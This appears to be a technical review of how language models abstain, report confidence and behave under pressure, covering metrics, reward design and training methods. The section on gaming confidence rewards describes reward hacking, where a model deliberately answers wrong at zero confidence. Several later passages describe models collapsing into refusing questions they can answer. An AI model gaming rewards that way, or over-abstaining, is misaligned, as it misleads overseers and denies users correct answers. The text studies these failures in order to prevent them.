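# Calibrated Abstention and Uncertainty Signals in Language Models Under Adversarial Pressure

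## Abstention, confidence and pressure: the basic concepts

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It can give a fluent answer to almost any question, including questions it has no means of answering. Abstention is when the model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge or because the question lacks the information. An uncertainty signal is anything in the model's text, or in the computation behind it, that indicates how likely an answer is to be wrong.

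Suppose someone is recorded reading "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks" aloud with one hand in painfully cold water. Software transcribes the recording, and a model receives the transcript with a request to rate the speaker's pain from 1 to 10. The words carry no information about pain, so if the request is polite and allows a blank, the correct response is a blank. The same request is then made on behalf of a physician who needs the rating at once, with the instruction that the model must give a number. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (De and Pavuluri, 2026) builds a test on this contrast.

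The model can still abstain. It can also answer 4 with a confidence of 15%, which lets the physician know that the answer is unreliable, or answer 4 with a confidence of 80%. Both are forced answers, meaning that the model gives them under pressure when it would otherwise have abstained. The answer at 80% is also a confident fabrication, because the evidence does not support it and the stated confidence hides that. Someone who only counts abstentions will record both answers as the same failure.

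### Abstention and safety refusal

A model can reply "I can't help with that" to two requests for unrelated reasons. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built matched pairs of such requests from shared templates. For example, one pair asks how to find the phone number of an invented person or of a real person whose privacy is at stake. The model should abstain in the first case because the invented person has no number. In the second, it may well have an answer but gives a safety refusal because the answer could do harm.

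Researchers do not distinguish consistently between "abstention" and "refusal". The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention as any refusal to answer a query, including refusals over harm. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) follows that usage and sorts the causes into ambiguous queries, missing knowledge and conflicts with human values. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, excludes refusals based on policy, safety or copyright. This narrower usage suits the study of uncertainty better, since a model can be quite certain how to answer a harmful request. However, Son and colleagues found that the two kinds of refusal share a large part of their internal representation, so a change aimed at one may affect the other.

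Abstention proper also has more than one cause. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at the prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight, so no amount of veterinary knowledge would settle the dose. Their benchmark also covers questions with no known answer, false premises, matters of opinion, unclear intentions, and events too recent for the training data. The test set in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) includes a different kind of question, about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. That question has a definite answer, and a model should abstain only if it does not know it.

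Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from the task and epistemic when it comes from the model's ignorance. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the two require different actions. If a request is ambiguous, the model should ask a clarifying question, but if it lacks a fact, it should look it up or pass the question on. A single confidence number does not show which kind of uncertainty is present.

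Studies also define abstention differently. Kirichenko and colleagues accept any response that avoids a direct answer, including one that expresses uncertainty or caveats. De and Pavuluri had each model set an explicit flag and report its confidence separately. A hedged guess could therefore count as an abstention in the first study and a low-confidence answer in the second, so comparing abstention rates across papers requires care.

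### Measuring confidence

Confidence is a number between 0 and 1 attached to an answer. It is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If $c$ is the confidence and $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, calibration means that $\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p)=p$ for every value $p$ that $c$ takes.

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. The analyst sorts $n$ answers into $M$ groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

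$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

A score of zero is perfect. The score depends partly on how many groups the analyst makes and where the boundaries between them fall, and Lin and colleagues warn that these choices can change which of two methods scores better.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a signal that ranks every right answer above every wrong one gives 1.

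When a model can abstain, two more quantities matter. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and accuracy on answered questions is the share of those answers that are right. Raising one usually lowers the other. In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage but improves accuracy on answered questions, provided that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

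Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It answers 60 and gets 48 right, so coverage is 60%, accuracy on answered questions is 80%, and there are 12 errors. It abstains on the other 40. If someone forces it to answer those too, it gets 8 right and 32 wrong. Coverage rises to 100%, total errors rise to 44, and accuracy falls to 56%.

How bad those 44 errors are depends on the model's confidence in them. If it gives the 60 original answers 80% confidence and the 40 forced answers 20%, it stays calibrated, because 8 of the 40 forced answers, exactly 20%, are correct. A threshold of 50% then keeps the original answers and discards the forced ones. If the model gives the forced answers 80% confidence too, all 100 answers have 80% confidence but only 56% are correct. The ECE is then 0.24, and no confidence threshold can separate the forced answers from the original ones.

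The comparison has two more cases. The table also gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better.

| Confidence on the 60 original answers | Confidence on the 40 forced answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 56% | 56% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

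With confidences of 99% and 90%, the model is grossly overconfident and has the worst ECE of the four. But it ranks the original answers above the forced ones, so its AUROC equals that of the well-calibrated model, and a threshold at 95% would filter out the forced answers. A signal can therefore rank answers well and still be badly calibrated, because ranking depends only on the order of the confidences. A confidence of 56% for every answer is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which answers to trust. Lin and colleagues use this case to show that calibration alone does not make a signal informative. Of the three measures, only the Brier score distinguishes the first row from all the others, because it penalises both poor calibration and poor ranking.

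Temperature scaling is a common fix for poor calibration. It divides the model's raw output scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. The analyst uses a separate set of questions to choose the number that makes confidence match accuracy as closely as possible. Scaling adds no information about which answers are right, so Kumaran and colleagues treat AUROC as unaffected by it.

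For the model that puts 80% on everything, temperature scaling could lower every confidence to 56%. The ECE would drop to zero, but the confidences would still not help separate right answers from wrong ones. Temperature scaling can also fail to help under pressure. A developer who checked calibration on the 60 answers the model gave freely would have found nothing to correct, so the model would still have put 80% on the answers it was forced to give.

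### Four sources of an uncertainty signal

All of these measures assume that a confidence number is already available. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) classifies the existing methods for producing one by the four sources it can come from. The methods differ in how much access to the model they require.

The model's own words are the easiest uncertainty signal to obtain, because even a person typing into a chat window can see them. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated as a number from confidence that a reader infers from hedging phrases. An "I don't know" is also a signal of this kind. But the model produces statements about its confidence in much the same way as the rest of its text, so they can be wrong in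 the same ways. Lin and colleagues list systematic overconfidence and a tendency to adapt to what the listener seems to prefer among their known weaknesses.

Before producing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the token probabilities in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers tend to score lower because they multiply more probabilities, so a common version averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. Phrasing also affects the score, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" get different probabilities even though they are the same answer.

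A chat user does not normally see token probabilities. A customer who uses the model through an API, the interface through which other software sends it requests, sees them only if the provider returns them, and providers have become more restrictive. According to OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-5.2*, that model returns token probabilities only when the customer switches reasoning off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* keeps this restriction for the later family, so customers get no token probabilities from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which cannot run with reasoning off.

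Agreement among repeated samples can be measured from a model's text output alone, by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers match. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how much the answers differ in meaning. A chat user could do this by hand and an API customer can automate it, but both need to generate several answers for each one they use. Agreement shows only that the model is consistent, because a model that has learned a common error can repeat it in every sample.

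The deepest level of access is to a model's hidden states, the vectors of activations that each layer computes at each word position as the model processes text. A probe, a small classifier trained on these vectors, can predict whether an answer is correct. Probing is based on the idea, as Kang and colleagues describe it, that fabricated and factual answers occupy different regions of the space of hidden states. Only the developer can read the hidden states of a closed model, but anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can read its hidden states. Papers often call the three levels of access black-box (text only), gray-box (token probabilities as well) and white-box (everything).

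### Pressure, by the access it needs

Access also limits what someone can do to a model. Conversational pressure requires the least access, since any user can insist, claim authority, assert a wrong answer or ask "are you sure?". *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) keeps the asserted answer the same and varies its source, from no source (a bare "The answer is X") to a numbered person, a named peer who hedges, and a panel of expert professors. Two control conditions assert no answer. One only asks the model to double-check its answer, and the other adds six neutral reminders so that the extra length is the same. Without controls like these, an experimenter could mistake the effect of a second look for the effect of social pressure.

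A company that builds a product on a model has more control still, because it writes the standing instructions that precede every conversation. It can demand a reply format with no room for "unknown". For customers who find that the model stops too often to ask questions, OpenAI suggests wording that tells it to infer what the user wants and complete the task. The guide to the earlier GPT-5.2 suggests wording that pushes the other way, telling the model to point out ambiguity and never to invent exact figures when uncertain. Companies can thus change when a model declines to commit itself by adding a few sentences to the prompt, and they may do so for ordinary commercial reasons, without hostile intent.

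The third level is control of the training data or the weights, the numerical parameters that training sets. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) traces abstention back to individual examples in fine-tuning, the later round of training that shapes how a model responds. It compares the effects of deleting an example, making it count more in training and rewriting its response. Whoever supplies some of those examples may therefore be able to influence when the model abstains. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can also steer it without changing the weights, by adding a vector to its hidden states as it runs.

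A model's token probabilities and hidden states may still be affected by pressure in the prompt, because the model computes them from the whole text, including the physician's demand. Only experiments can show whether these signals stay stable when the model's stated confidence changes under pressure.

### Two directions of harm

Pressure can suppress an abstention that the model ought to make, as when the 100-question model had to answer everything and made 32 extra errors. It can also induce an unnecessary abstention. Suppose that someone pushes the same model into abstaining on 30 of the 60 questions it would have answered, including 24 it would have got right. Errors fall from 12 to 6, but half the correct answers are lost too. Accuracy on answered questions stays at 80%, and the model is still calibrated at 80% confidence, so the loss shows up only in coverage, which falls from 60% to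 30%.

Studies therefore need to measure both too little abstention and too much. Itai and colleagues report two rates. The abstention rate is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains, and the over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. A model that declined every question would score 100% on both, which is the best possible abstention rate but the worst possible over-abstention rate. Kirichenko and colleagues use recall, which is the same as the abstention rate, and precision, which is the share of a model's abstentions that were warranted. They concentrate on recall because precision was generally high in the models they tested.

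High precision under ordinary conditions does not guarantee high precision under attack. Itai and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, using a vector in its middle layers. Adding the vector made the model abstain on more of the answerable questions, and subtracting it made the model answer more of the questions it should have declined.

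## Theory: what rewards and guarantees imply about abstaining

Whether a model abstains too much or too little depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a blank. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p-\lambda(1-p)=(1+\lambda)p-\lambda .$$

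Abstaining earns nothing, so answering pays only if

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

This rule goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on recognition systems that can reject an input. The 100-question model from the last section, with an 80% chance of being right on 60 questions and a 20% chance on the other 40, shows how much the penalty matters:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score, answering all 100 | Expected score, answering only the 60 | Score, answering none |
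|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56 | 48 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 12 | 36 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −76 | 12 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −340 | −60 | 0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should answer every question, including the 40 it will mostly get wrong. With a penalty of 1 or 3, it should answer only the 60 it has an 80% chance of getting right. With a penalty of 9, even an 80% chance is too low, so it should abstain on everything. The model's knowledge is the same in all four cases, so an abstention rate alone does not show whether a model is too cautious.

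### Accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models count only right answers, so a wrong answer carries no penalty and scores the same as "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a main reason why models still make things up, because developers choose and tune models by their test scores. Under this scoring, abstaining is never optimal, however unsure the model is. An abstention always scores zero, while at least one possible answer has some chance of being right and so has an expected score above zero.

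In a review of ten benchmarks that popular leaderboards use, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade responses on a scale of 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair response that contains fabrications.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025, using the 4,326 factual questions of the SimpleQA benchmark. With the safeguard, a model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This cut errors in all four models, but it also cut accuracy. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, while its score with a penalty of 1 for each error rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer competing on accuracy would thus have a reason to leave the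 safeguard out.

Grading helps explain why fabrication persists, and Kalai and colleagues trace its origin to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no learnable pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. The bound weakens as the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. A model that always replied "I don't know" would escape the bound, but it would be a very poor predictor of text. So errors are not inevitable for a system that can abstain, but pretraining does not teach a model when to do so, and accuracy-based scores discourage developers from teaching it later.

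They propose stating the penalty in the question itself. If the instructions set a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each error, then answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3, as in the *Nature* version.) Awarding $t$ points for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive. The 2025 paper calls it behavioral calibration when a model follows the stated threshold at every value of $t$.

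If the threshold is stated, one model can be best at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model will score higher under some penalties and a bold one under others. Real users rarely state a threshold, so a model that follows such instructions perfectly may still misjudge the stakes in an ordinary conversation.

### How a confidence reward can be gamed

A developer can also have the model answer every question and reward it for stating an accurate confidence. The Brier score seems suited to this. If the model states confidence $c$, the reward is $-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, so the expected reward is highest when $c$ equals the true chance of being right.

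A model can influence whether it is right, which creates a problem for the Brier reward. A right answer at 100% confidence and a wrong answer at 0% confidence both earn 0, the maximum. An honest attempt with probability $p$ of success, reported at confidence $p$, earns $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is negative whenever the outcome is uncertain. The easiest way to earn the maximum is therefore to answer wrongly on purpose and report 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. When they trained a small model on the Brier reward alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero.

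Adding one point for a right answer removes the incentive. An honest attempt now earns

$$p\bigl[1-(1-p)^2\bigr]-(1-p)p^2=p^2 .$$

This is above zero for any $p>0$ and rises with $p$, so it always pays to try, and to try as well as possible.

The same repair fails for the logarithmic reward, another standard way to score probabilities. With the extra point, a right answer scores $1+\ln c$ and a wrong one scores $\ln(1-c)$. At $p=0.2$, an honest attempt scores $0.2+0.2\ln 0.2+0.8\ln 0.8\approx-0.30$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero scores about 0.

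| Reward | Honest attempt, $p=0.2$ | Honest attempt, $p=0.5$ | Honest attempt, $p=0.8$ | Deliberate error at 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier alone | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Brier plus a point for correctness | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Logarithmic plus a point for correctness | −0.30 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0 |

Under the logarithmic reward with the extra point, a deliberate error has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. A model could therefore stay accurate on easy questions and deliberately answer hard ones wrong.

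Tan and colleagues derive a general condition that explains the difference. Besides making honest confidence optimal, a safe reward must give at least as much for a right answer as for a wrong one at the lowest confidence the model can report. The Brier reward with the extra point just meets this condition, since both outcomes get 0 at zero confidence. The logarithmic reward fails it because a right answer at near-zero confidence gets an enormous penalty. A developer can fix this by giving the logarithmic reward less weight and barring confidences very close to 0 or 1. Doubling the Brier reward's weight relative to the point for correctness violates the condition, so the model gets a higher expected reward by answering wrong on purpose when $p<0.5$.

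Tan and colleagues show that averaging the tests with stated penalties over many thresholds, with any positive weights that keep the average finite, gives a reward that nobody can game in this way. Weighting each threshold $t$ by $2(1-t)$ gives exactly the Brier reward with the extra point for correctness, so training on that reward in effect prepares a model for every threshold at once.

In practice, a grader may count "Unknown" as a wrong answer. If it does, a model under a flawed reward can earn the maximum by replying "Unknown" at 0% confidence, and it may look modest even when it could have answered. Under the Brier reward with the extra point, an honest attempt always earns more. That reward therefore favours models that answer everything and report how unsure they are, and it leaves the decision to abstain to whoever reads the confidence.

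### Why training may not reach the optimal rule

All of these results describe the best possible policy, and none shows that a trained model follows it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the same answering threshold and adds that it characterises "idealized behavior, not an empirical guarantee". The model may misjudge its chance of being right, and training may not find the optimum.

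When the instructions stated the penalty, the four models in the SimpleQA study abstained more as it rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Part of the difficulty comes from how reinforcement learning works. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model produces a group of responses to each question, perhaps eight. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes responses with positive results more likely. If the model abstains in all eight responses, every reward is zero, so no response is above average and the model learns nothing from that question. If the model answers a question only 1% of the time, about 92% of groups will contain only abstentions. Training can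 therefore stall on a question that the model could have answered.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the penalty's size when a group contains only two distinct rewards. For example, if six responses abstain and two are wrong, each abstention gets +0.58 and each wrong answer gets −1.73, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. He and colleagues found that most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards, so the size of the penalty rarely affected training. They fixed this by leaving out the division and shrinking the rewards at very high thresholds.

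The missing penalty also moves the threshold for answering. When answers are so rare that a group contains at most one, training reinforces a right answer as strongly as it discourages a wrong one, so the break-even chance of being right is 50%. With a penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only when that chance is above 82%, but training also pushes it to answer when the chance is between 50% and 82%. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives this effect and a more serious one that doesn't depend on the division.

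#### The collapse into abstention

Developers usually add an anchor to reinforcement learning, a penalty for drifting away from the original model. It ought to stop a model that normally answers from sliding into constant abstention. Che and colleagues prove that it can fail to. Let $a$ be the probability that the model answers a question, $v=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ the corresponding log-odds, $v_0$ their original value, and $\beta$ the strength of the anchor. For a single question, training pushes $v$ by an amount proportional to

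$$a(1-a)\bigl[(1+\lambda)p-\lambda-\beta(v-v_0)\bigr].$$

The first two terms in the brackets are the expected score from answering, and the last is the anchor's pull back towards the original model. Both are multiplied by $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. So as the model stops answering, the reward signal that could train it to resume and the anchor's pull both weaken.

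This alone would not make a model abstain on questions it can answer, because the reward favors answering those. Collapse also requires that answering everything loses points on average and that the questions share a limited set of parameters, so that learning to abstain on hard questions makes the model abstain on easy ones too. If each question had its own adjustable parameter, the model would learn something close to the optimal rule.

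Training can steadily raise the score and still end well below the best achievable one, as the 100-question model shows. The model is right 56% of the time on average, so with a penalty of 3, its expected score starts at −76 when it answers everything. If training pushes it towards total abstention, the score rises steadily towards 0, which would look like improvement on the reward curve. The best achievable score is 12, from answering only the 60 questions it knows fairly well.

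Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on trivia questions. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer and that were not in the training set. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had stopped answering questions it still knew the answers to. In a control run, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions and the median stayed at 1.000, which is strong evidence for the proposed cause.

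A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, also collapsed into abstaining within ten steps. It kept abstaining for about 6,000 more steps and then largely recovered, as the theory predicts for some models, but this was a single run.

The proposed fix removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, and the reward combines the Brier score with a bonus for correctness. Whoever deploys the model then sets the confidence threshold below which it abstains. The bonus must be worth more than one point. At exactly one point, a calibrated model with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $p^2$, which is flat at $p=0$, so a model that gets every answer wrong and reports zero confidence has no gradient to improve.

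With this method, the share of questions on which the small model's confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A trained linear probe read this confidence from the model's hidden state, so the result supports using a trained internal signal but doesn't test confidence that the model puts into words.

It is unclear how often the collapse occurs in practice. The experiments used one family of models, training data chosen to meet the conditions, and a forced choice between answering and abstaining at the first token. Free-form abstentions may behave differently. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models with a penalty of 1 and saw no runaway abstention. Che and colleagues reply that replacing the intended penalty with 1 changes nothing when it is already 1, and that the training data probably did not make answering every question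 a losing strategy.

### Conformal abstention and its guarantee

If abstention is left to deployment, someone has to choose the confidence cut-off below which the model abstains. Chow's rule gives the right cut-off only if the model's confidence is calibrated. Conformal methods avoid this assumption by setting the cut-off from errors the developer has counted. In its standard form, conformal prediction returns a set of candidate answers that contains the correct answer with at least a chosen probability. Conformal abstention adapts this method to a system that gives one answer or none.

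Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a closely related procedure based on confidence intervals. The developer runs the finished model on a set of calibration questions with known answers and records an uncertainty score for each response and whether it was wrong. Any uncertainty signal will do, including token probabilities or semantic entropy. The developer also fixes a list of $K$ candidate cut-offs in advance. Each cut-off accepts the $n$ responses whose uncertainty is low enough, and the developer computes an upper bound on their true error rate:

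$$\text{observed error rate}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The second term is a safety margin for having seen only $n$ cases, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the whole procedure fails. The developer picks the loosest cut-off whose bound is at most the target error rate $\alpha$.

Suppose that the target is 10%, the accepted chance of failure is 5%, and there are 20 candidate cut-offs. Three of them might give these results:

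| Answers accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Safety margin | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 17.3% | 18.3% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,200 | 72 | 6.0% | 5.0% | 11.0% |

Only the middle cut-off qualifies. The strictest one looks excellent but rests on too few cases for this formula. An exact binomial bound, which Dong and Shinnou also allow, would lower its bound to about 8%. If no cut-off qualifies, the procedure reports that the target cannot be met, which is more useful than an unjustified cut-off.

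The procedure guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, any cut-off it returns keeps the error rate among answered questions at or below $\alpha$. Some earlier methods guarantee less. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that they bound the joint probability that the model both answers and is wrong. For the 100-question model, that probability is 12% (12 errors in 100 questions), although 20% of its answers are wrong. A system can also lower the joint probability by answering fewer questions. Neither kind of guarantee covers each topic separately, so a system that meets its target overall may still miss it on a rare topic.

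The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the later ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. An adversary who picks the questions breaks this assumption, so the theorem, though still true, no longer applies. In the example, 40 of the 1,000 accepted answers were wrong despite low uncertainty. An adversary who works out what kind of question produces those errors can ask only that kind. The uncertainty scores stay low, so the answers pass the cut-off, and the error rate can approach 100% despite the 10% guarantee.

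If only the mix of questions has changed, and the developer knows how, reweighting the calibration questions can restore the guarantee. This correction does nothing against the attack in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), where social pressure to conform changes the model's behaviour but the questions stay the same, so every question keeps a weight of 1. The assumption can also fail without an attacker. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines cases where the tasks stay the same but the procedure that produces the scores changes.

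Another option is to keep adjusting the abstention rule as feedback arrives. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) develops such a method and tests it with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B on questions that switch between two trivia collections, with a target of 10%. Such a method can respond to a new kind of question only after receiving feedback on it, so it offers little protection against the first few questions of that kind.

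## Training experiments: teaching models to say "I don't know"

A developer can train a model to reply "I don't know" when it would probably be wrong, whereas conformal methods leave the model unchanged and choose a cut-off for it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, some of which are abstentions. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses and a grader rewards or penalises them.

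### Relabelling the questions a model gets wrong

No dataset comes with labels for what a particular model knows, so the developer has to test the model first. R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the supervised method that later studies most often compare themselves with. Pan and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for TIAR, carried it out in three steps:

1. Ask the model each training question 256 times.
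2. If none of the 256 answers is right, replace the correct answer in the training set with "I don't know". Otherwise, keep the correct answer.
3. Fine-tune the model on the edited training set.

The second step sets a very low bar for knowledge. If a model gets a question right 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 256 answers will be right, so the question will usually count as known. The fine-tuning then encourages the model to answer similar questions, which it nearly always gets wrong. The labels also describe the model before training and stay fixed as training changes it.

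R-Tuning does reduce errors, but it can also greatly reduce the number of right answers. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from 2024, using questions from the Natural Questions dataset. On new questions from the same dataset, wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 18.4%, but right answers also fell, from 38.7% to 24.8%. The loss of right answers was larger on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where the original model got 81.7% right and the fine-tuned one abstained on 87.8%.

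The outcome depends heavily on the starting model. In Pan and colleagues' tests, R-Tuning gave the best abstention scores of any method on two datasets with Qwen3-8B, but it was the weakest method with Llama 3.1 8B. They also tried preference training, which teaches a model to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer on questions outside its knowledge. This also made Llama abstain too much. On one dataset, Llama's accuracy was 69.6% with preference training and above 87% with the other methods.

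### Rewards for three outcomes

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels, because the grader scores whatever the model writes at that point in training. TruthRL (Wei et al., 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the scoring rule from the last section with a penalty of 1, so a model scores best by answering only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

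Gao and colleagues compared TruthRL with a reward for accuracy alone, again on Llama 3.1 8B. The accuracy-only reward raised correct answers on Natural Questions from 38.7% to 56.3%, but the model stopped abstaining entirely and got the other 43.7% wrong. With TruthRL, the model abstained on 53.6% of questions, got 11.5% wrong, and answered 34.9% correctly, slightly below the original 38.7%.

A much smaller incentive can also produce abstention. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above 10%. In one version of their training, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, fell from 65.9% to 18.8%, while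 right answers rose from 33.7% to 41.2%. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0% and right answers from 2.7% to 0.7%. The model could answer so few SimpleQA questions correctly that abstaining on nearly all of them was the right policy, even with a 10% threshold.

Models learn to abstain faster than they learn to answer correctly. When Wang and colleagues trained MiMo-7B, another small open-weight model, its error rate on TriviaQA fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, but its accuracy began to climb only after the error rate had levelled off. A developer who stopped training early would therefore have a model that abstained more but was barely more accurate.

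### Varying the penalty

Few real uses call for a penalty of exactly 1. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate model for each of several penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They used Qwen3.5-4B and the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The table gives results for three of the models on 2,538 test problems, with scores per 100 problems calculated from the reported rates.

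| Penalty in training | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on answered questions | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 100% | 88.6% | 11.4% | 88.6% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | about 94% | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 93% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | about 66% | about 63% | 2.75% | 95.8% | 60 | 35 |

Training with a penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and lost only one right answer in every 100 problems. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 avoided another 3.5 errors but lost about 25 more right answers, which is worthwhile only if avoiding one error matters more than getting about seven right answers.

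The separation was cleaner on logic puzzles about an island where each inhabitant either always lies or always tells the truth. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 of these puzzles. With no penalty, it answered everything and was right 84% of the time. With a penalty of 1, it answered about 80% of the puzzles and was right on about 95% of those. With a penalty of 10, it answered about two-thirds and was right on more than 99% of those. The models trained with moderate penalties abstained far more often on hard puzzles (60–95%) than on easy ones (5–10%).

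The puzzle experiments also came close to the collapse that the theory predicts. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around training step 80, then fell back to 10% by step 300. A developer who had stopped that run at step 80 would have concluded that the penalty was unusable. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

No single model was best at every penalty. On the puzzles, the model trained without a penalty scored highest when errors carried no penalty, averaging 0.84 points per puzzle, but it averaged −2.36 with a 20-point penalty per error. The model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 at that same 20-point penalty. On MATH, the model whose training penalty matched the test penalty scored highest in three of five cases, and models trained with neighbouring penalties were close behind in the other two.

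### Two attempts to prevent collapse

Gao and colleagues attribute excessive abstention to the makeup of the response groups that GRPO compares. Early in training, many of the groups that include abstentions otherwise contain only wrong answers. An abstention in such a group always scores above average, so training makes abstention more likely, whatever the exact rewards. With batches of 64 questions, the model trained with TruthRL's reward ended up abstaining 100% of the time, after which it had nothing left to learn from.

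KARL makes the reward depend on the group of responses to a question. If at least one response is right, the question counts as solvable, and a right answer earns 1 while a wrong answer or an abstention earns −1. If no response is right, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer −1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use this reward and the other half use a plain accuracy reward, under which a group of only errors and abstentions produces no training signal. In the second stage, all questions use the KARL reward, to turn the remaining errors into abstentions.

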